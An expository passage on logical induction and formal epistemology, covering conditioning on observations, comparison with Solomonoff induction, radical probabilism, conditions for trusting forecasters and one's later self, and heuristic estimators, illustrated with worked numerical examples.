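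For logical induction, the answer depends on whether its method of combining traders works at a realistic scale. Garrabrant and colleagues propose testing this by choosing a limited subject and a collection of fast traders, using a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find prices at which the traders nearly stop trading, and checking whether those prices come to follow logical patterns. They left this as an open empirical question.

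## Probabilities for empirical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues restrict their paper to logical uncertainty, but most reasoners also have to learn from observation. A logical inductor can do this without changes to the algorithm. One adds symbols for the data to the formal language and treats each observation much like a theorem.

Let b_n stand for "the sensor's nth reading is 1". If Γ has no axioms about these symbols, every b_n is independent of Γ, and only the reading can settle it. In the simplest arrangement, the deductive process lists b_n or not-b_n when the reading arrives. The algorithm's input is a list of numbered statements that doesn't mark which are readings and which are theorems, so after a reading of 1 the probability of b_n rises towards 1 as a theorem's would.

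The definition of a deductive process requires a program that generates the whole list, and there may be no such program for real data such as coin tosses. The algorithm can still run, since it needs only the list up to today, and the proof that no trader exploits its prices doesn't use this requirement. Some later proofs do use it, because their traders rerun the deductive process to find out whether a bet has settled. With real data, those traders would need access to the data.

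### Conditional probabilities

One can also leave the deductive process alone and condition on the readings. Garrabrant and colleagues define

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ) if P_n(φ and ψ) < P_n(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

The cap at 1 is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. In the paper's example, "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 on day 17 while ψ has a price of only 0.01, so the uncapped ratio would be 1,200 per cent. If ψ has a price of 0, every sentence, even a contradiction, has conditional probability 1 given ψ.

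They prove that the conditional prices nevertheless form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. The same is true for a growing body of data: if ψ_1, ψ_2, … is an efficiently computable sequence, the prices

P_n(φ | ψ_1 and … and ψ_n)

form a logical inductor over Γ together with all the sentences in the sequence. One can therefore get an inductor for Peano arithmetic by starting with pure logic and conditioning on the axioms.

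A bet that is void if ψ is false shows why this works. Suppose a share of "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 50 cents, so the conditional probability of φ given ψ is 0.4. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of ψ for 20 cents. If ψ is false, nobody owes anything. If ψ is true, the trader is 60 cents ahead when φ is true and 40 cents behind when φ is false, just as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. So a trader that could exploit the conditional prices could make matching trades at the original prices and exploit those too.

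The matching trades divide by the price of ψ, so this price must stay bounded away from 0. As the reasoner conditions on more sentences, their conjunction becomes less probable. But if a program can list the sentences and they are consistent with Γ, uniform non-dogmatism keeps the limit probability of the conjunction above some fixed ε.

Sequences of fair coin tosses have no such minimum probability, because a particular sequence of n results has probability 2^(−n). No program can list the results in advance either, so the theorem does not apply. The algorithm prices only finitely many sentences each day, and it may not price the one describing the sequence that occurred. That sentence would then have a price of 0, and every probability conditional on it would be 1. It is safer to let the deductive process list such data.

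The two methods can assign different probabilities even when both apply. Two inductors over the same theory can converge to different probabilities for a sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves.

### A sensor and a slow program

Suppose a sensor displays the output of a known program g, which takes a year to run and outputs a single bit. A coin toss determined whether the input was 1 or 2, and the reasoner did not see the result. The theory has a new symbol c for the input, an axiom that c is 1 or 2, and an axiom that the sensor reads 1 exactly when g(c) = 1. Proving whether g(1) = 1 takes a year of computation, and no proof from these axioms can settle whether c is 1.

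Suppose the reasoner initially assigns probability 0.5 to each of "c = 1", "g(1) = 1" and "g(2) = 1", and treats them as independent. The eight combinations of truth values then have equal probability, and each new fact rules some out.

| What happens | c = 1 | g(1) = 1 | g(2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Data: the sensor reads 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Calculation: g(1) = 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
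| Calculation: g(2) = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At first, the reading changes her probabilities for two mathematical claims but not for the input, because she has no idea which input is more likely to produce a 1. The calculations then settle the empirical question of how the coin landed. If she had finished both calculations before looking at the sensor, her probability for "c = 1" would have stayed at 0.5 until the reading raised it to 1. How much of a price change comes from data and how much from calculation therefore depends on their order.

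She can also use a reading before any calculation about it has finished. Suppose g produces a new bit for each input every day. In the runs completed so far, the bit was 1 nine times in ten for input 1 and one time in ten for input 2, and nobody knows a faster way to predict the bits. A logical inductor can learn these frequencies, as it does for the digits of π. If today's reading is 1, the probability that c = 1 should rise from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A year later, the calculation may show that g produced a 0 for input 1 that day, and the probability must then fall to 0.

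These figures are for an ideally coherent reasoner, and a logical inductor may be far from them in a single case like this.

### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor gives a standard for learning from data alone. The universal semimeasure M(σ) is the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with the string σ when it is fed random bits from a fair coin. Simple strings get high values because short programs produce them. If a 30-bit program prints a thousand 1s, M gives that string at least 2^(−30), whereas a fair coin would produce it with probability 2^(−1,000). M is a semimeasure rather than a measure because some programs print σ and then run forever without printing more, so M(σ0) + M(σ1) can be less than M(σ).

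Now let P_∞(σ) be the limit probability that the readings b_1, b_2, … begin with σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string σ,

P_∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

P_∞ dominates M, meaning that P_∞ gives every string at least C times the probability that M gives it, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the string. If C were 1/1,024, the total log loss of P_∞ would exceed M's by at most 10 bits, however long the string is.

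*Logical Induction* also proves that M does not dominate P_∞. Suppose the sentences of arithmetic are numbered and b_i means that sentence i is true. A program can list a theory that requires these bits to obey logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so P_∞ gives that theory positive probability. M cannot, because a program supplied with random bits would then have a positive chance of printing a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible. Conditioning M on more axioms each day is therefore not enough to get a good logical reasoner, because the probability of all the axioms so far would go to 0 and the conditional probabilities could become unreliable.

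Domination holds only in the limit. On any given day, the algorithm assigns a price of 0 to every sufficiently long string, while M assigns every string a positive value. Better daily prices would not fix this, because no program can compute coherent probabilities that dominate M. Given such a program, one could build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which it assigned the lower probability. The program would then assign the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). But a fixed program would generate the sequence, so M's value for those bits would never fall below some positive constant.

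A reasoner has a weaker guarantee about her probabilities on day n. If a polynomial-time program generates the readings, provability induction applies to the theory with the data added. Her day-n probability for the correct value of the nth reading then approaches 1 as n grows, even if the sensor reports that reading much later. If the program is slower, she still learns to predict the readings, but her probability for the nth reading may not become accurate until long after day n.

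### Price changes without new evidence

A Bayesian who learns e replaces P(φ) with P(φ | e) for every φ. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* gives two conditions under which this is appropriate. She must have become certain of e, and her beliefs conditional on e must have stayed the same, a condition called rigidity.

A logical inductor's price changes need not meet either condition. The price of a newly listed sentence can remain well below 1, and conditional prices can change from day to day. Prices can also move when the deductive process has listed nothing relevant. In the earlier example with two traders, the price of φ fell from 0.4 to 0.3 overnight because Budgeter had cancelled one trader's orders. Similarly, if 90 per cent of the sentences priced at 0.8 have turned out true, traders who notice this will buy other sentences at 0.8 and push their prices up. A Bayesian could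 make the same correction only if her original probabilities allowed for such errors in her judgement.

One can describe such a change afterward as conditioning on evidence. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is what she would get from evidence 1.5 times as likely if φ is true as if it is false. But nobody observed this evidence, and one can calculate the figure of 1.5 only after learning the new price. The algorithm finds that price by searching for a point where the traders' orders nearly balance. Sam Eisenstat later devised a modified inductor whose changes are all Bayesian updates.

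David Lewis's betting argument for conditioning might seem to count against the inductor. Suppose a reasoner's probability for φ given e is 0.6, but a bookmaker knows that she will move to 0.5 when she learns e. He sells her φ for 60 cents today, with the bet void if e is false. If e is true, he buys φ back for 50 cents and keeps 10 cents. A small side bet on e makes his profit certain.

To exploit a reasoner who departs from conditioning, a bookmaker has to know the reasoner's new price in advance, and a polynomial-time trader usually cannot compute a logical inductor's new price. But if that price were 10 cents too low in case after case, a trader could profit by making the same bet each time, without computing the price. The logical induction criterion therefore allows isolated departures from conditioning but rules out a lasting pattern that an efficient trader could profit from.

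The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already rejected the view that every rational change of belief comes from learning a certainty. If a glimpse of e leaves someone with probability q for it, his rule gives

new P(φ) = q × P(φ | e) + (1 − q) × P(φ | not-e).

Suppose the sensor's display is smudged and the reasoner is only 80 per cent sure that it shows a 1. In the first version of the example, a reading of 1 would give "g(1) = 1" a probability of 0.75 and a reading of 0 would give it 0.25, so the new probability is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The rule still assumes rigidity, which Jeffrey did not think held in general. He called his wider position radical probabilism. On this view, learning also has no ideal, unbiased starting point, which fits an algorithm whose early prices depend on an arbitrary ordering of programs.

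Radical probabilism and logical induction both allow a change of belief to be rational without being an update on something learned. In a talk on the subject, Demski described radical probabilism as "more or less the same insight" as logical induction. But Jeffrey's reasoner has coherent probabilities at every moment, and his position leaves open how she should arrive at new ones. Logical induction doesn't require coherence at every moment, and it supplies an algorithm for computing the new probabilities.

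### Claims that nothing will ever settle

Observations can neither prove nor refute some empirical claims. One example is "from some day on, the sensor reads only 0", written with a single predicate for "the nth reading is 1" instead of the separate symbols b_n. A million zeros in a row would not prove it, and a 1 tomorrow would not refute it, since that 1 could be the last. A proof can use only finitely many readings, and any finite set of readings is compatible with both the claim and its negation. If Γ contains nothing else about the sensor, the claim remains independent however many readings the deductive process lists, and its limit probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

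In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) look for a market that handles such claims better. They note that simpler claims are easy to handle. A share in "Bob will die" can pay $1 when he dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 now, which the holder must return if Bob dies.

For a claim of the form "there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y)", checking only numbers up to t on day t and paying accordingly can give the wrong payout. For example, if R(x, y) means that x is at least as large as y, the check succeeds every day with x = t, although no number is at least as large as all others. The sensor claim has the same problem, because one can always pick today as the day after which every reading is 0, since there are no later readings yet.

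Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can make payments that tend to 1 for every true sentence with four alternating quantifiers ("there is … for every … there is … for every …") and to 0 for every false one. Under such a rule, a sentence would be true exactly when its payments tend to 1, meaning that for every margin there is a day such that on every later day the payment is within that margin of 1. This condition uses only three alternating quantifiers, which cannot express everything that four can.

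They also object that logical induction ignores the structure of such sentences and reveals nothing about how ψ(x) relates to "there is an x such that ψ(x)". This is too strong, because the deductive process for a theory such as Peano arithmetic includes the theorems of first-order logic. One of these is that ψ(7) implies "there is an x such that ψ(x)", and the inductor's prices come to conform to it. The inductor does lack the tighter link between a general claim and its instances that Gaifman proposed, but no program can achieve that link for arithmetic, even in the limit.

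Their other main objection is that a logical inductor assumes its theory, whereas ideally it would come to believe a theory because that theory made money on the market. Starting from pure logic only partly answers this objection. The inductor then gives the axioms of arithmetic a positive probability, but conditioning on them amounts to assuming them.

Their own market has traders bet on a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier chooses numbers for each "there is", a Falsifier chooses them for each "for every", and either may name any finite set of numbers. After they have chosen for every quantifier, the remaining claim can be checked, and the Verifier wins $1 if it is true. For the sensor claim, the Verifier might name day 1,000 and the Falsifier days 1,001 to 5,000. The Verifier wins if all those readings are 0, so the bet settles by day 5,000.

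The price of a share is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that this price need not equal the traders' probability that the claim is true. A trader may be sure that a winning reply exists for every move the Falsifier could make, but will pay little for the share if unable to find one. They connect this with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires providing a way to find it. A logical inductor's price is closer to an ordinary probability. However, two inductors that receive the same readings may converge to different prices for the sensor claim, and no later reading will show which was better.

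## Conditions for trusting another forecaster

A reasoner often learns a forecaster's opinion before she learns the truth. The forecaster may be someone else, such as a meteorologist, or the reasoner herself after another year of calculation. Leaving logical inductors aside for now, let P be her current probabilities, which are coherent and known to her, and let Q(φ) be the probability the forecaster gives to a claim φ. For simplicity, suppose Q(φ) has only finitely many possible values. She may not know which value is correct, but she assigns a probability to each. Her expectation of Q(φ), written E_P[Q(φ)], is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities.

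She might trust the forecaster in any of these senses:

- **Martingale condition:** P(φ) = E_P[Q(φ)]. Her probability equals her expectation of the forecaster's.
- **Simple trust:** P(φ given Q(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t for every t, and the same for not-φ. If she learns only that the forecaster gives φ at least 0.7, she gives it at least 0.7 too.
- **Reflection:** P(φ given Q(φ) = q) = q for every q she thinks possible. If she learns the forecaster's probability for φ, she matches it.
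- **Deference:** P(φ given Q = ρ) = ρ(φ) for every φ, where ρ is a complete set of probabilities. If she learns everything the forecaster thinks, she adopts all of it.

Deference implies reflection. If she learns only that Q(φ) = 0.7, many complete sets of probabilities may still be possible, but under each of them she would give φ 0.7. Her probability is an average of these, so it is 0.7 as well. Reflection implies simple trust for a similar reason. If she learns that Q(φ) is at least 0.6, she averages over values that are all at least 0.6. Reflection also implies the martingale condition:

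P(φ) = Σ P(Q(φ) = q) × P(φ given Q(φ) = q) = Σ P(Q(φ) = q) × q = E_P[Q(φ)],

where the sums run over the possible values q.

The converse implications fail. Suppose a forecaster gives rain in the valley a probability of 0.5 every day, and rain in the hills 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the others. It rains in the valley on 80 per cent of the days when the hill forecast is 0.9, and on 20 per cent of the other days. Someone who hears only the valley forecast should match it, so reflection holds for that claim. Someone who hears both forecasts should give rain in the valley 0.8 when the hill forecast is 0.9 and 0.2 when it is 0.1, so deference fails. Reflection nearly implies deference if it has to hold for every claim, including combinations such as "rain in both places", as Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues note in *Deference Done Better* (2021).

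Simple trust does not imply the martingale condition either. In an example from the same paper, the reasoner assigns φ probability 0.5, and the forecaster assigns it 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If she learns that the forecast is above 0.2, she can conclude that φ is true, so simple trust holds. But her expectation of the forecast is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, not 0.5, so the martingale condition fails. The forecaster is too cautious, and she does better to move to 1 or 0 after seeing its forecast than to match it.

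### The backwards forecaster

Suppose that Q gives φ 0.9 when φ is false and 0.1 when φ is true, and that she thinks each case has probability one half. Her expectation of the forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals her own probability, so the martingale condition holds for both φ and not-φ. Yet if she let this forecaster choose her side of an even $1 bet on φ, she would lose $1 every time. The forecasts are still useful to anyone who knows to reverse them, since a forecast of 0.1 shows that φ is true. The martingale condition does not rule out such a forecaster because it constrains only the average forecast, not whether the high forecasts come when φ is true.

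A martingale is a sequence of uncertain quantities X_1, X_2, X_3, … in which the expected next value, given the values so far, is always the current one:

E[X_(n+1) given X_1, …, X_n] = X_n.

A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is an example of a martingale. Another is the sequence of probabilities that a Bayesian gives φ as evidence arrives. If she gives φ probability 0.5 now, and has probability 0.4 of seeing evidence that would raise this to 0.8, then not seeing it must lower her probability to 0.3, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

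Let X_1 be her present probability for φ, X_2 the forecast, and X_3 the truth value of φ (1 if true, 0 if false). The martingale condition relates only X_1 and X_2. Reflection relates X_2 and X_3 by requiring that the expected value of X_3, given a forecast of q, be q. The backwards forecaster satisfies the martingale condition but violates reflection, because φ is always false when the forecast is 0.9.

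### One's own later opinions

The forecaster may be the reasoner herself at a later time. Michael Goldstein argued in 1983 that her expectation of a quantity today should equal what she now expects her expectation of it to be tomorrow. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen named and defended the stronger condition of reflection. Haim Gaifman generalised the idea in 1988 by counting any source of probabilities as an expert if one satisfies reflection towards it. Brian Skyrms connected reflection with learning. If a reasoner satisfies reflection towards each of her later opinions, given her opinions up to then, her successive opinions form a martingale from her point of view, and by Doob's theorem she is certain that they will converge.

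Van Fraassen's original argument was a Dutch book spread over time. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) illustrates it with a boy who values a block at three marbles today and knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block now and buys them back for nine blocks later, losing eight blocks. Someone who gives φ 0.5 today and is certain to give it 0.2 tomorrow can lose money in the same way, by buying a betting ticket on φ today and selling it back for less tomorrow. For other violations of reflection, the bookmaker can use Lewis's bet against people who depart from conditioning, with "tomorrow I will give φ 0.5" as the evidence.

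According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), David Christensen and others objected that reflection has unpalatable consequences. One standard counterexample involves a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it gives "I will be able to fly tonight" almost no probability, but expects to give it 0.99 later. Reflection would require her to give it 0.99 now. Another counterexample involves ordinary forgetting. Someone eating spaghetti is sure that she is eating it. In a year she will have forgotten the meal and will give "I ate spaghetti that evening" a probability of 0.1, because she eats spaghetti one evening in ten. Reflection would require her to lower her probability to 0.1 now, which would be absurd while she is eating it.

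A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either person. The second, the forgetful diner, would pay 99 cents for a ticket on spaghetti tonight and sell it for 10 cents next year. But a bookmaker can also profit from two friends who disagree, by buying from one and selling to the other, and this doesn't show that either friend is irrational. The diner disagrees with her later self, and she has good reason to. Her sure loss is evidence of a defect somewhere in her opinions over time, but it doesn't show that her opinions today are defective.

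Van Fraassen had another defence, which *Reflections on reflection* calls voluntarism. On this view, saying "φ seems 90 per cent likely to me" expresses a commitment, much as a promise does, rather than merely describing the speaker's state of mind. Adding "but I may well think otherwise later, for no good reason" is then like making a promise while admitting that one may not keep it. This explains why violations of reflection sound odd, but not why the diner should commit herself to the opinion of someone who has forgotten the evidence.

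By 1995 van Fraassen no longer relied on Dutch books, and he stated a weaker General Reflection Principle, which requires one's present opinion to lie within the range of the opinions one might later have. His example is a forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. a 50 per cent chance of rain, although his own manual implies that the 8 a.m. update will be below 20 per cent whatever data arrive overnight. Listeners normally treat the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, but this forecast is predictably too high, and showing this requires no betting argument.

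The martingale condition implies that her probability lies in this range, since an average lies between the extremes. Simple trust implies it too. If t is the lowest forecast she thinks possible, she knows that Q(φ) ≥ t, so P(φ) ≥ t, and the same argument for not-φ gives the upper limit. The range principle permits even the backwards forecaster. It also permits most cases of drugs and forgetting, provided the reasoner leaves some chance that the drug won't work or that she will remember. The principle is still wrong if she is certain of the later mistake.

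Nielsen and Wofsey derive a version of the range principle without bets or promises in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*. They consider methods that estimate the long-run frequency of 1s in a sequence of 0s and 1s. They require that a method converge to the right frequency, which alone places no limit on its first million estimates, and that no other convergent method be faster. One method is faster than another if it sometimes gets permanently within some margin of the right frequency earlier, and never later. They prove that a finite set of estimates can belong to a method that meets both requirements exactly when each estimate lies between the lowest and highest estimates that might come next.

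In one example, a method estimates 0 after seeing a single 0, and then estimates 0.5 whether the next digit is 0 or 1. Changing the first estimate to 0.5 never delays convergence, because the method would move to 0.5 anyway, and it sometimes speeds convergence up. The argument applies only to someone who wants to reach the truth quickly and whose later estimates serve that aim. Estimates changed by the drug or by forgetting don't serve it, so a natural restriction is to require reflection only towards later opinions one expects to reach by learning. Reflection is then part of trusting a later self, but it doesn't settle whether that self deserves trust.

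### Letting the forecaster decide

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who will update by conditioning. Whatever she observes, the option she then chooses is at least as good, by her new probabilities, as the one she would have chosen without the observation. Averaging over the possible observations gives the result. The same proof works if she defers to a forecaster. Suppose she expects the forecast for φ to be 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. An even $1 bet on φ has an expected value of zero for her today, but if she can choose a side after the forecast, she expects to win $0.90 − $0.10 = $0.80.

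Dorst and colleagues use this consequence to define trust. On their account, she trusts a forecaster if, for every decision, she would rather have the choice made using the forecaster's probabilities than her own. They call this condition Value.

For bets on a single claim, Value comes down to simple trust. Take a bet that wins 1 − t dollars if φ is true and loses t dollars if it is false. The forecaster accepts it when Q(φ) ≥ t, so compared with declining, she expects to gain

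P(Q(φ) ≥ t) × (P(φ given Q(φ) ≥ t) − t).

If simple trust holds, this is never negative. The not-φ half of simple trust ensures that letting the forecaster decide is also at least as good as always accepting.

A reasoner can delegate a decision to someone whose forecasts she would not adopt. The forum post *local trust* describes Alice, who is overconfident when she gives a claim 75 per cent. Suppose Alice gives φ probability 1 a quarter of the time and is always right. Another quarter of the time she gives it 0.75, and φ is true in 70 per cent of those cases. In the remaining half she gives it 0 and is always right. A bet wins $10 if φ is true and loses $28 if it is false. Alice accepts at 0.75, which loses $1.40 on average, but she also accepts when she is certain of φ, so her choices gain an average of $2.15 over all cases. Someone who knows only these frequencies would give φ 0.425, decline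 the bet and gain nothing. The example satisfies simple trust but not reflection.

Trusting a forecaster could instead mean expecting it to be more accurate than oneself. A scoring rule measures accuracy. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth value. Dorst and colleagues consider strictly proper rules, under which someone who assigns φ probability 0.7 expects 0.7 to score better than any other number. They report Benjamin Levinstein's theorem that, subject to some technical conditions, simple trust in a forecaster about φ is equivalent to expecting it to be at least as accurate as oneself about φ under every such rule.

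A reasoner may expect a forecaster to do better than she does by one scoring rule, yet there can still be bets she should not let it decide. In another of their examples, she assigns φ a probability of 0.4. She thinks the forecaster is equally likely to assign φ 0.9, in which case φ has an 80 per cent chance of being true, or 0.4, in which case φ is false. She therefore expects a Brier score of 0.165 from the forecaster and 0.24 from herself, where lower is better. But if the forecaster is offered a bet that wins 15 cents if φ is true and loses 85 cents if it is false, it will accept whenever it assigns φ 0.9, and she expects it to lose an average of 5 cents each time it does.

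### Forecasters unsure of their own forecasts

Deference and reflection also face a problem when a forecaster is unsure what its own probabilities are, even if no drugs or forgetting are involved. For example, a person may not know exactly how confident she is, or a program may not have finished computing its own output. Dorst and colleagues call such forecasters modest.

Suppose the cautious forecaster knows that it assigns φ probability 0.9 if φ is true and 0.2 if φ is false. When it gives φ 0.9, it also gives 0.9 to the claim "Q(φ) = 0.9", because that claim is true exactly when φ is. If the reasoner learns that Q(φ) = 0.9, she becomes certain of it, but to match the forecaster she would have to give it only 0.9. The same contradiction arises for any forecaster that might be modest, however good its forecasts are.

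A popular repair, New Reflection, asks her to adopt the probabilities that the forecaster would have if it too learned what its forecasts were:

P(φ given Q = ρ) = ρ(φ given Q = ρ).

The cautious forecaster passes this test, since it would become certain of φ on learning that its forecast was 0.9. But the backwards forecaster also passes. If it knows its own habits and learns that it gave φ 0.1, it will conclude that φ is true. New Reflection constrains only what she thinks of the corrected forecasts, so she may still regard the actual ones as useless or even misleading.

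Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between these, total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E_P[X given E_Q[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

A person totally trusts a forecaster if, for any quantity X and threshold t, learning that the forecaster's estimate of X is at least t makes her own estimate at least t. Simple trust is the special case where X is 1 if a claim φ is true and 0 if it is false. Total trust is compatible with modesty because it uses inequalities. A modest forecaster is unsure what its own estimates are, so it may revise an estimate on learning that it is high, but one would expect the revision to be upwards.

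Total trust is provably equivalent to Value. To see that Value implies total trust, suppose total trust fails, so that for some X and t, a person's estimate of X is below t in the cases where the forecaster's is at least t. If the forecaster must choose for her between X and a fixed sum slightly below t, the forecaster picks X in just those cases, where she would rather have the fixed sum, so Value fails too. The other direction shows that a forecaster she can trust with every choice of this kind is also safe to consult on decisions with many options.

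Simple trust in each individual claim does not guarantee this. In one counterexample, the reasoner assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possible worlds. A bet pays $29 in the first, loses $3 in the second and loses $13 in the third.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −$0.26 |
| Forecaster in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | +$6.90 |
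| Forecaster in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | +$0.30 |
| Forecaster in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +$0.60 |

Simple trust holds for every claim about which world is actual, even conditional on other such claims. But the forecaster is certain to accept a bet on which she expects to lose 26 cents.

They also show that a person can totally trust a forecaster if and only if two conditions hold. Her probabilities must be a weighted average of the sets of probabilities that the forecaster might have. Each of those sets must be a weighted average of the other sets that the forecaster thinks it might have and the set it would adopt if it learned its own forecasts. The cautious forecaster meets this second condition. For example, its forecast of 0.9 is seven eighths of 1, the corrected forecast, plus one eighth of 0.2, the other forecast it might have. The backwards forecaster fails because its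 forecast of 0.1 cannot be an average of 1 and 0.9.

Total trust does not imply the martingale condition, because it allows any weights in the average of the cautious forecasts. The reasoner's 0.5 is an average of 0.9 and 0.2 with weights 3/7 and 4/7. The martingale condition would require the weights to be her probabilities for the two forecasts, which are 1/2 each.

Whether this matters depends on the bets available. If the cautious forecaster is her later self, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on φ from her for 50 cents today and sell it back later at whatever price she thinks is fair at that point. She expects that price to be 55 cents, so she expects to lose 5 cents. Dorst and colleagues exclude such trades because their terms depend on her later opinion. They prove that if each bet must have fixed terms, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from a change of opinion exactly when Value fails.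 They are inclined to think that losses at variable prices don't show irrationality, though they say the question needs more discussion. Traders in a logical inductor's market buy and sell at whatever price the inductor posts, so a predictable drift in prices matters there even if the later prices are good guides to decisions.

### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot compute. If N is a billion, about one in a billion whole numbers near e^N is prime, so there should be about 1,000 primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, though a proof may be out of reach. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what conditions a program that makes such estimates should meet. They mainly want to understand neural networks, whose properties are often too complex to prove. They write G(Y | Π) for the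 program's estimate of an expression Y given a set Π of formal arguments.

Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without arguments about particular digits, a reasoner should count each as 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

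Their guiding principle is that the program should not be able to predict its own errors. One way to make this precise is iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

This is the martingale condition with the same program in both roles. Given only the first proof, its estimate of what it would say after the second should be 90.5. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the program's estimates of other quantities from the same arguments, or from some of them, give no help in predicting the error:

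G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

Christiano and colleagues do not construct a program that meets these conditions, and they doubt that the conditions are enough. A program could satisfy iterated estimation, however bad its estimates were, by checking whether an expression has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, returning G(Y | Π′). The conditions also place few constraints on estimates for simple inputs, since each condition involves the program's estimate of its own output.

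They therefore try replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over many expressions. The counterpart of iterated estimation requires an average error of zero, and a counterpart of error orthogonality, self-accuracy, requires the error to be uncorrelated with the estimate in the sense that

average of (Y − estimate) × estimate = 0.

The backwards forecaster's errors are 0.9 when φ is true and −0.9 when φ is false, which average to zero. But the average of error times estimate is (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 2 = −0.36, so the forecaster is not self-accurate. Reflection is stricter still and requires the errors to average to zero separately for each value of the forecast.

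Even these averaged conditions are hard to meet when a program has to combine several arguments. The first test case is the expected product of n normally distributed variables with mean zero. This equals a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, or about 650 million terms for 20 variables. Each argument adds up some of these terms. Combining two arguments by a weighted sum with no correlated errors requires knowing how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this overlap is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. They conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the arguments would work either.

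Sampling gives an approximate answer, and the method is provably efficient unless some of the estimates are nearly redundant. It could be extremely slow if two arguments each cover an enormous number of terms and differ in only one.

The second test case is the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row and using each column once. Christiano and colleagues consider three estimates of it, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. A weighted sum of these can satisfy the accuracy conditions, but it gives negative estimates for some tables with no negative entries. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate avoids this, and there is a natural argument for doing so, but the result fails the accuracy conditions. These conditions also depend on which expressions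 one averages over, and that choice seems arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the original conditions. They still think a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable in some precise sense, but say they have no definition of this that they find satisfactory.

Heuristic estimation has a different aim from logical induction. A heuristic estimator reasons deductively, working out what the given arguments imply about a quantity Y, and its estimate is only as sophisticated as those arguments. A logical inductor reasons inductively, giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. It might assign probability 0.1 to "the next digit is a 7" because a tenth of the earlier digits were 7s, whereas the estimator treats the digits as equally likely until an argument shows otherwise. The two also differ in how their errors could become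 unpredictable. The designer of a heuristic estimator has to find a rule for combining arguments that makes its errors unpredictable. In a logical inductor's market, any efficient trader that keeps finding a predictable error can profit from it, so conditions on the inductor's trust in its own later prices can follow from the logical induction criterion without being built in.

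## Self-knowledge and self-trust of a logical inductor

A logical inductor can assign prices to claims about its own prices. A program computes those prices, and Peano arithmetic can describe any program and prove what it outputs. "P_n(φ) is above 0.7" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and the inductor assigns it a price. The results below assume that Γ is strong enough to describe computations in this way.

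Running the program up to day n would settle this sentence. But the program is very slow, and the deductive process may not prove the answer until long after day n, so the reasoner has to assign the sentence a probability without a proof. Traders can still correct her mistakes about today's prices. They don't have time to run her program, but their orders may refer to today's prices, so they can bet on those prices without computing them.

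### Expectations

To compare today's price with a later one, the reasoner needs an expectation of the later price. Garrabrant and colleagues define her expectation of any quantity X that a formula picks out uniquely, as long as Γ proves that X lies between 0 and 1. For example, X could be the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise, or the price of φ on some later day.

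The obvious definition divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, multiplies the lower end of each by the price of "X lies in this interval", and adds the results. This can go wrong while prices are still incoherent. If the reasoner gives 0.9 both to "X is between 0.5 and 0.75" and to "X is between 0.75 and 1", these two intervals alone contribute 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125, although X cannot exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore average the prices of n threshold sentences on day n:

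E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

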